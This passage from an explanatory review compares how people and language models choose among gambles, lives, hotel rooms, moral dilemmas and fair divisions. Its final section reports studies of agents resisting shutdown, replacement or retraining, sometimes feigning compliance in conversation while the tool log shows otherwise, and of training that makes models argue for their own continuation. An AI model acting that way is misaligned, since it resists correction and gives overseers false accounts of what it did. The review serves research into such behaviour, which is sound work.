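| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
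| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer and larger models moved in opposite directions on the two kinds of question. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to only one preference question, and its successor Claude 3 Opus to four. On beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro was right about two questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro about all ten. (The rise in human-like preferences with size alone was not statistically significant, though the rise with newer generations was.)

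Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more human, while more data and computing power improve its beliefs. Memorization could also produce this pattern, because textbooks often reprint these questions and present the typical answer to a preference question as what people choose, but the typical answer to a belief question as a mistake. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles to make memorization less likely. The reasoning models they tested, which are newer than the conversational ones, were nearly indifferent to risk and slightly less human-like, so human-like preferences don't simply increase with capability.

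The results of a forecasting task are harder to explain by memory. The models saw a chart of a fluctuating series and predicted its next values. People in the original experiment expected each movement to last longer than it did. The smaller models made the same error, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were nearly right about the next value. These three made the error when they had to predict five steps ahead, and also when the prompt explained how the series worked. That explanation had made no difference to people.

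Telling the models to think like a rational investor increased their rational answers to preference questions by only 4.3%. Giving them a summary of prospect theory and telling them to avoid the mistakes it describes reduced their rational answers to three of those questions by about 29%.

### Choosing between two lives

In the largest matched comparison, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues showed people pairs of short biographies and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The biographies were versions of 28 basic stories, each three to five paragraphs long, about a person's work, family, friends, hobbies and death. The versions differed in income, age at death (from 60 to 90) and year of birth, and some also mentioned hardship at work or good health before the final illness.

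About 3,000 Americans made 31,272 choices between pairs of options in the spring of 2025, and many returned for a second round. The experimenters excluded anyone who rushed or appeared to be using AI, and weighted the rest to match the adult population. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs.

GPT-5.4 was told that it was an adult American, so its answers were imitations, and the study tests how well it predicts what Americans choose. In one version it had to reply immediately with a single letter, and in the other it could reason first. It could not have copied the answers, because nobody had yet published the human results.

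Two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22 (0.61 minus 0.39). The correlation between GPT-5.4 and a person was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned. The model's answer is therefore a better guide to which life a stranger would choose than another stranger's answer.

This doesn't mean that the model understands people better than people do. A stranger's choices are a poor guide to someone else's partly because people are inconsistent. When people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49. GPT-5.4's correlation with itself was 0.83, or 0.88 with reasoning. A stranger may also have unusual tastes, whereas a model can give a typical answer every time.

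Abdel Haq and colleagues separate random answers from real disagreement by assuming that each answer is either a real preference or a random pick. A person's two answers to the same question match more often than chance only if both are real, so the correlation between repeated answers is the square of the share of real answers. For people this correlation is 0.49, so 70% of answers are real and 30% are random. For GPT-5.4, 9% are random, or 6% with reasoning. The correlation between two different people is well below 0.49, so people must also disagree with each other. With the randomness removed, on average about 80% of people would prefer one life in a pair and 20% the other.

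These numbers limit how well any model could do. If GPT-5.4's real answers always followed the majority, its correlation with people would be

$$0.70 \times 0.91 \times 0.59 = 0.38.$$

The first two factors are the shares of real answers from people and from the model, and the third is the average majority minus the average minority. The observed 0.33 is 86% of this limit. With reasoning, the limit is 0.39 and the model reaches 92% of it. Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference in 86 to 92% of pairs. The ratio treats the model's other choices as unrelated to the majority's, though some will match by chance. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with rates as low as about 65% or as high as 100%.

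The study then values each feature of a life in terms of income, by dividing the feature's effect on the choice by income's effect. The table shows GPT-5.4's values as multiples of the human ones, calculated from the published coefficients.

| | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 1 | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Avoiding hardship at work | 1 | 0.69 | 1.75 |

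Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's values for longevity and hardship were within 50% of the human figures, and neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning, its values were 75% above the human figure for hardship and 127% above it for longevity, and the longevity difference was significant. The human values for good health and year of birth were too imprecise to compare.

GPT-5.4's direct answers were also closer to people's answers than its reasoned answers were on everything else in the stories. Each of the 28 stories has a value, expressed as income, that covers its family life, career, friendships and so on. The direct answers accounted for 84% of the variation in the human values, and the reasoned answers for 58%.

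Reasoning made the model better at predicting people's choices but worse at reproducing the exchange rates behind them. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model focus on the most striking features of a story, while trade-offs between income and years of life depend more on feeling. Anyone using a model to estimate what people would pay for a longer life should therefore not pick the version that best predicts their choices.

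Even the direct answers don't establish that GPT-5.4 values life as people do. An error of 45% would matter a lot in deciding whether a safety regulation is worth its cost. The model was also playing an American, so its answers don't show its own preferences, if it has any.

### Spending a user's money

An assistant that books hotels or rearranges appointments has to put a price on someone else's comfort. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models that they were assistants who made all of a user's decisions. The researchers then offered various sums for the user to wait, walk, go hungry or accept a painful electric shock. They defined the price of an inconvenience as the sum at which the model accepts half the time.

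For a 60-minute wait, the price ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a shock at half of the user's pain tolerance, the price was about €1 for Llama 3.3 and about €149 for GPT-4o, while Mixtral rejected even €1,000. Some answers would annoy almost any user. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, and most of the models undervalued or refused at least one offer of money for no inconvenience. When asked why, they often replied that such an offer was suspicious.

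Cedro and colleagues had no human respondents, so they can't say which of the models' prices are too low. But small changes in the prompt changed the prices so much that no single human figure could match them all. GPT-4o's price for the hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user asked in the first person. Llama's rose from €0.96 to more than €1,000 when the question was in Chinese.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) repeated the waiting task with five newer models and varied only the user's country. All five put the highest average price on Europeans' time, and four put the lowest on Africans'. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, priced a European's hour at $6.60 and an African's at $2.30.

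Average income in a country explained more than 80% of the variation in the prices DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 set for an hour in a waiting room. A measure of human patience from earlier surveys explained less than 30% for any model, but it is a weak benchmark because it measures patience about delayed money. Lower prices in poorer countries may match what users there would accept, but they also mean that two people with the same assistant get different deals because of where they live. The wording of the prompt again affected the results. Under one version, Mistral Large 3 set the price at the $25 maximum for all 193 countries.

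*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* has a proper human benchmark. It gave models the assistant's role and 240 choices between two hotel rooms, using the features and prices from a 2015 survey for a hotel in Hong Kong. The table shows how much extra people and models would pay per night, in Hong Kong dollars.

| | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
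| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| One floor higher | 22 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |
| Smartphone for guests | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

All three models would pay less than people for the view and a higher floor, and much more for the club and the right to cancel. Gemini, the newest, is the closest to people overall. Smaller models gave no usable figures, because they kept choosing the first room or chose as if higher prices were better.

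Part of the high value placed on the club came from the prompt, which described its breakfasts and evening cocktails. When the experimenters cut that description, Llama's figure for the club fell from 1,874 to 864. A hotel could presumably exploit this by writing more about whatever it wants to sell. The largest figures are also extrapolations. Rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, so no choice could directly show that a feature was worth more than the HK$1,600 difference.

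Describing the user in the prompt greatly changed Gemini's choices. In the human survey, business travellers would pay 513 for the club and leisure travellers 411. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything and who wanted maximum comfort, Gemini's figure rose from 849 to 92,562. When it described a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. Both responses follow the instructions, and price arguably shouldn't matter to someone who isn't paying. But few students would give up a refundable booking to save a trivial sum, and few companies would pay an unlimited amount for club access.

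*Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) compared how GPT-4o and people value travel time. The researchers had the model imitate people of a given age, sex, education and hourly wage, and rank 13 routes that differed in cost, time and whether there were trucks on the road. The routes came from a study of human drivers published in 2001. On average, GPT-4o valued travel time about as highly as people did. As with people, the value depended on income and the purpose of the trip, but these effects were weaker, especially the effect of income.

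### Which differences recur

Models answer more consistently than people when the same question is repeated. GPT-5.4 was far more likely than a person to choose the same life when a choice was repeated, and the leading models in Ge and colleagues' experiment were more decisive than the pooled human answers. But changes in wording or order that should be irrelevant shifted the models' answers in nearly all of these studies, often by more than they shifted people's. In the life stories, for instance, the order of the two biographies affected GPT-5.4's direct answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

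Models also tend to divide money more equally than people do. GPT-3.5 gave a stranger's money almost the same weight as its own. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that, in games where one player decides how to share a sum, most of the models they tested favoured equal splits more strongly than people did in similar experiments. The models kept more when the social context was hidden, so the difference depends on the model recognising that it is sharing with someone.

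Bare facts about a person usually change a model's answers too little. GPT-3.5's choices stayed the same whatever age, sex or education the prompt gave it, whereas people's choices varied with these traits. GPT-5.4 predicted individual choices between lives no better when given the respondent's age, sex and family situation, or even their answers to eight questions about their attitudes. A user's country is an exception, since it strongly affected the price models put on the user's time. Stated wishes tend to change the answers too much, as the student and the business traveller show. A few examples of the user's past choices can be just as misleading. After being shown three expensive rooms, the models would pay six to ten times as much for the club.

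Whether a language model is more or less cautious about risk than people depends on its training, the format of the gamble and the formula the researcher fits to the choices, so no general difference has emerged. The price a model puts on a user's time or comfort varies even more from one model to another.

Uniformity could matter most when many people use the same few models. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, review early evidence that AI agents' purchases would vary less than people's. In one study they cite, agents concentrated their purchases on a few products, and model updates substantially shifted market shares even though the shoppers' tastes had not changed.

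## People and language models compared on moral choices

The Moral Machine experiment of 2018 asked people whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. In one dilemma, the car can carry on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. The experiment collected 40 million such decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, presented the dilemmas as text and asked models which outcome was better for autonomous driving. The answers are therefore judgements about what a car should do, and a respondent might act differently when driving.

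### Whom the car should spare

The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Eight describe the potential victims, who may be people or pets, many or few, young or old, female or male, fit or unfit, of high or low status, pedestrians or passengers, and law-abiding or not. The ninth is whether the car must swerve to spare them. Researchers calculate an average effect for each attribute, the difference it makes to a group's chance of being spared when everything else varies at random. If the effect of youth is 0.5, respondents spare the young 75% of the time and the old 25% when the two are on opposite sides. An effect of 0 means age makes no difference, and a negative effect means respondents favour the old.

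If $m_k$ is a model's effect for attribute $k$ and $h_k$ is the human one, the distance between them is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}.$$

The table uses rounded figures for GPT-4o from *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024). Some of the human figures quoted there differ slightly from one part of the paper to another.

| Preference | People | GPT-4o | Squared difference |
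|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| Young over old | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | above 0.5 | at least 0.16 |

These seven attributes alone give a distance of about 0.77. Status, swerving and rounding bring it to the reported 0.9 to 1.0.

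A program that chose by coin toss would have an effect of 0 for all nine, a distance of 1.1 or 1.2 from the human list. GPT-4o was only a little closer to people than this. Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, was no closer than the coin toss because it favoured passengers, the unfit and people of low status. The closest model in the 2024 study, a version of GPT-4, had a distance of 0.6.

The measure also penalises firm views, even popular ones. The human effect of 0.1 for gender means people spared women about 55% of the time. A model that always spared the woman would side with the majority but be off by 0.9, while a coin flip would be off by only 0.1. A model that always followed the majority on species, number, age, status, fitness and gender would be about 1.6 from the human list, even if it matched people exactly on the other three attributes. So a short distance means the model's answers split in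 roughly the same proportions as a crowd's. A single person with firm views would also be far from the human list.

### Larger models are closer, but not by much

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's network. (The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are estimates, because their developers don't publish them.) The distance fell with size $S$ according to

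$$D \propto S^{-0.10}.$$

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer to people, since $10^{-0.10}$ is 0.79. A model has to be about a thousand times as large to halve the distance. In one of the published fits, a typical model's distance from people is 1.39 with one billion parameters, 0.89 with 100 billion and 0.71 with 1,000 billion. By that fit, models with fewer than roughly five to ten billion parameters are further from people than the coin is.

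Size is a poor guide when choosing between two particular models, because it explains only half of the variation in distance ($R^2 = 0.50$, on logarithmic scales). A typical model's distance differs from what its size predicts by about 20%, which is as much as a tenfold difference in size would change it. In the 2024 study, for example, the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had distances of 0.8 and 1.6.

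Models that reason before answering were closer to people, but mainly among small models. Takemoto's coefficients imply that reasoning shortens the distance by about 30% at one billion parameters, 20% at ten billion and 9% at 100 billion, and that the effect disappears at around 500 billion. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, though nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show.

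The 2024 study is still the best account of which attributes differ, because the 2026 paper discusses only the total distance. Most of the models it covered shared the human preferences for saving people over pets and for saving more lives, often more strongly. Many gave more weight than people do to gender and to obeying the law, and preferred to save less fit people. The choice between pedestrians and passengers was especially unstable. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7), while a later one strongly favoured pedestrians (0.7). These results may not hold for current models, but these are the attributes to check first.

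### Dividing a treasure

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same questions that 150 people had answered in 2024. Each respondent plays one of four pirates who have divided ten items, and knows how much their own share is worth to them. In one version, the respondent also learns how the other pirates value the shares and may swap shares with one of them. The table shows how often respondents made each kind of swap when it was available.

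| Who gains from the swap | People | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the respondent | 72% | 99% | 35% | 67% |
| Both (or at least neither loses) | 48% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Only the other pirate | 17% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

All seven models made at least 80% of the mutually beneficial swaps, while people made fewer than half. A high rate doesn't show that a model cares about the other pirate. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-R1 both made 85% of these swaps, but GPT-5.6 Terra took nearly every swap that raised its own total, even when someone else lost, while DeepSeek-R1 turned down most swaps that would have harmed someone. Only the first row of the table shows this difference. People may have missed some good swaps, since each question contains ten separate valuations.

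Six of the seven models never made a selfless swap. Han and colleagues suggest that people made them out of concern for others, but did not test this. The human figure seems to come from 7 swaps in 41 opportunities. With the life stories, people seem to have picked at random 30% of the time. If they did the same here, with four possible replies, they would make any given swap 7.5% of the time by chance, which would account for about three of the seven swaps. It would help to know whether people gave up value more often when the other pirate gained a lot and they lost little.

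The models' lack of generosity may depend on how the question is posed. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When a model was asked whether to swap, and another pirate had a more attractive share, its reasoning was mostly about its own payoff. This fits Cook and colleagues' finding that models kept more in sharing games when the experimenters hid the social context. Models may treat a list of dollar values followed by an offer to trade more as a sum to maximise than as an occasion for sharing.

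In other versions, respondents judged whether their share was acceptable or decided whether to accept a swap without knowing the other pirates' valuations. Across all versions, people and models ranked the standards of fairness in much the same order, but the models were stricter. When nobody preferred anyone else's share to their own, people treated the division as fair 81% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra always did. Under a weaker standard, each pirate gets at least as much value as they could secure by sorting the items into four piles and receiving the worst one. People were satisfied with such a share 46% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra less than 1% of the time, when the share was worth less than a quarter of the treasure to them. A perfectly fair division often doesn't exist when the items can't be cut up, so an agent this strict could reject deals that the person it represents would accept.

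Larger models didn't agree with people more often here. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, gave the same answer as the matched person 67% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 55% for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Takemoto's result for car crashes therefore doesn't extend to moral choices in general.

### How bad a mistake would be

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on a more practical judgement, how much harm a wrong answer to a question would do. A mistake in a practice algebra problem does little harm, but a mistake about a dose of medicine may cause an overdose. Judges saw four questions at a time and picked the ones where an error would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on the answer. A logit model turned the picks into a severity score for each question. Several language models judged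 15,000 questions, and 25 master's and doctoral students judged 1,500 of them. The rank correlation between the models' scores and the students' scores was 0.71.

A correlation of 0.71 is a fairly close match, but we would need to know how well two panels of students agree with each other to tell how near it is to the best possible. Agreement rose as Lei and colleagues pooled more judgements from either people or models, so some of the shortfall is probably noise. They also checked whether the match came only from broad differences between topics, such as medicine and algebra, by shuffling the models' scores among questions from the same source. None of 9,999 shuffles produced a correlation as high as 0.71, so people and models also agree about individual questions, though the test doesn't measure how much. The judges were predicting harm to someone else, which depends on knowledge as much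 as on values.

### What the agreement is evidence of

These comparisons usually measure a model against an average of people's answers. Chawla and colleagues found that the Moral Machine average hides large groups with different priorities. Takemoto notes that the participants were mostly Western, but defends the method for keeping the strength of each preference instead of marking one answer as correct. However, as with the town divided over a park and a clinic, a weak average preference could mean either that people are indifferent or that two groups disagree. Measuring a model's distance from each country's or group's preferences would be more informative than measuring its distance from the overall average.

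Training a model on human answers doesn't necessarily fix this. When Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 on them, it improved on some questions mainly by giving the most common human answer, without getting better at distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones.

A model may also give the human answer because its training data included reports of the experiment. Takemoto replies that the dilemmas are random combinations of attributes, so a model is unlikely to have seen the same ones in training, and that the pattern holds across developers. But a model trained on reports that people prefer to save the young could apply this finding to a new dilemma, and models from different developers could share the pattern because they are trained on much the same web text. The differences between GPT-4o's choices and people's are better evidence against copying. A model that repeated the published results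 would favour the fit over the unfit and give pedestrians only a slight advantage, and GPT-4o did neither.

A language model can predict what people would do without giving the same answer itself. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. It asked them whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it?" When a best friend burgled a house, for example, o3-mini answered that reporting it was right but that people wouldn't. Across all the cases, the models' predictions about people varied widely with the seriousness of the crime and the closeness of the relationship, while the models' own decisions stayed closer to what they had called right.

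The model may only be giving the socially acceptable answer, and it has no family to protect. The paper cites evidence that people also judge by stricter standards than they expect others to follow. Its own human check was a pilot with four annotators, which is too small to show whether people's stated decisions would differ from the model's.

The reasons models give sometimes contradict their choices. In Takemoto's first study, PaLM 2 tended to save the smaller group, but when asked why, it often answered that fewer people would die. Its negative effect for number of lives may therefore reflect a misreading of the dilemma rather than a preference for more deaths.

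The hardest objection to answer is that replies to dilemmas, even consistent ones, may not predict action. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) applied a version of the GARP test to 39 models' answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone pain. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of random choosers, whereas about two would be expected by chance. Seror leaves open whether the stated views carry over into advice or action, and points out that surveys of people have the same limitation.

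UtilityBench provides some evidence on this. Lei and colleagues give a model 1 point for a correct answer, take away 2 for refusing a question it could have answered, and take away the severity $L$ for a wrong answer. The best policy is to answer only if the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p \ge \frac{L-2}{L+1}.$$

At a severity of 10, the model should be at least 73% sure before answering, and at a severity of 100, at least 97% sure. A model that ranks errors as people do may still not be careful about the worst ones. Qwen 3.7 Plus was one of the judges of severity, but an instruction to consider the risk before answering barely changed its own score for deciding when to answer (from 0.663 to 0.666 on a scale from 0 to 1). A simple hint about refusing raised that score to 0.768. The instruction about risk helped DeepSeek V4 Flash more, raising its score from 0.606 to 0.749.

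### Outcomes that concern the machine itself

The exchange rates over lives that Mazeika and colleagues measured included the model's own well-being, and their list of outcomes contained several about AI systems. The gap between words and actions is easier to observe with such outcomes. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated person hand an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, brief a replacement or accept retraining, and then compared the conversation with a log of the agent's tool use. Across 15 models, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26% of episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

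In 43% of these cases, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but, according to the log, never took the step it had promised or claimed. A questionnaire would have counted those agents as willing. Self-preserving behaviour blocked the change more often when the outcome was more severe, in 24% of episodes where the change meant deleting the agent and 12% where it only restricted the agent.

These figures don't establish that the agents value their own survival. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by behaviour and make no claim about intent. Some agents cited the unfinished task rather than their own fate. The definition also covers proposing alternatives and returning a delegated decision to the person in charge. An employee asked by a manager to decide whether to abolish their own job might well do both, and many people would think it proper.

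A model's apparent preferences about itself also depend on how others have trained and described it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on short examples that defend the model's continued operation, for instance by pointing to the context and working relationships that a shutdown would destroy. The strongest form of this training made models argue the same way in longer conversations about shutdown and replacement. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), scores for things like a model's parameters, current context and objective shifted sharply depending on whether the model thought of itself as, for example, a set of weights or a single running instance. A researcher who asks a model about "your" deletion should therefore specify what would be deleted.

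No human experience matches all of this, but some of the machine's situations have reasonable counterparts.

| Outcome for the machine | Question for a person | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| A newer model takes over its work | Would you fully brief the person replacing you? | The person loses wages |
| It must report its own faults | Would you report a mistake that could cost you your job? | The person has a career to protect |
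| Developers change its preferences | Would you accept a treatment that reversed one of your preferences? | The treatment is imaginary |
| Someone makes a copy of it | Would you want an exact duplicate of yourself? | Nobody has any experience of this |
| Someone deletes every copy | What would you give up to avoid dying? | Death may have no equivalent for a model |

The first two are the most promising, because people face such decisions at work. Mazeika and colleagues' question about reversed preferences also needs little change, since a researcher can describe such a future to anyone.

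Matched pairs would make the answers easier to compare. Zhang and colleagues use them in some scenarios, keeping the decision the same and changing who bears the loss. Suppose a person would give up 50 days of library opening to keep their own job and 5 days to save a stranger's, while a model would give up 6 days to avoid its own replacement and 3 days to prevent another model's. The person weighs their own case ten times as heavily as the stranger's, and the model weighs its own twice as heavily as the other model's. These ratios can be compared without a common unit, and they partly adjust for the difference between losing a job and being replaced by a newer model.

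SurvAIval had no human respondents, and no published study appears to have asked both people and models such questions. The workplace scenarios would be the easiest place to start, because the simulated manager and tools already exist. A volunteer could take the agent's place, and researchers could score the volunteer and the model by the same rules.
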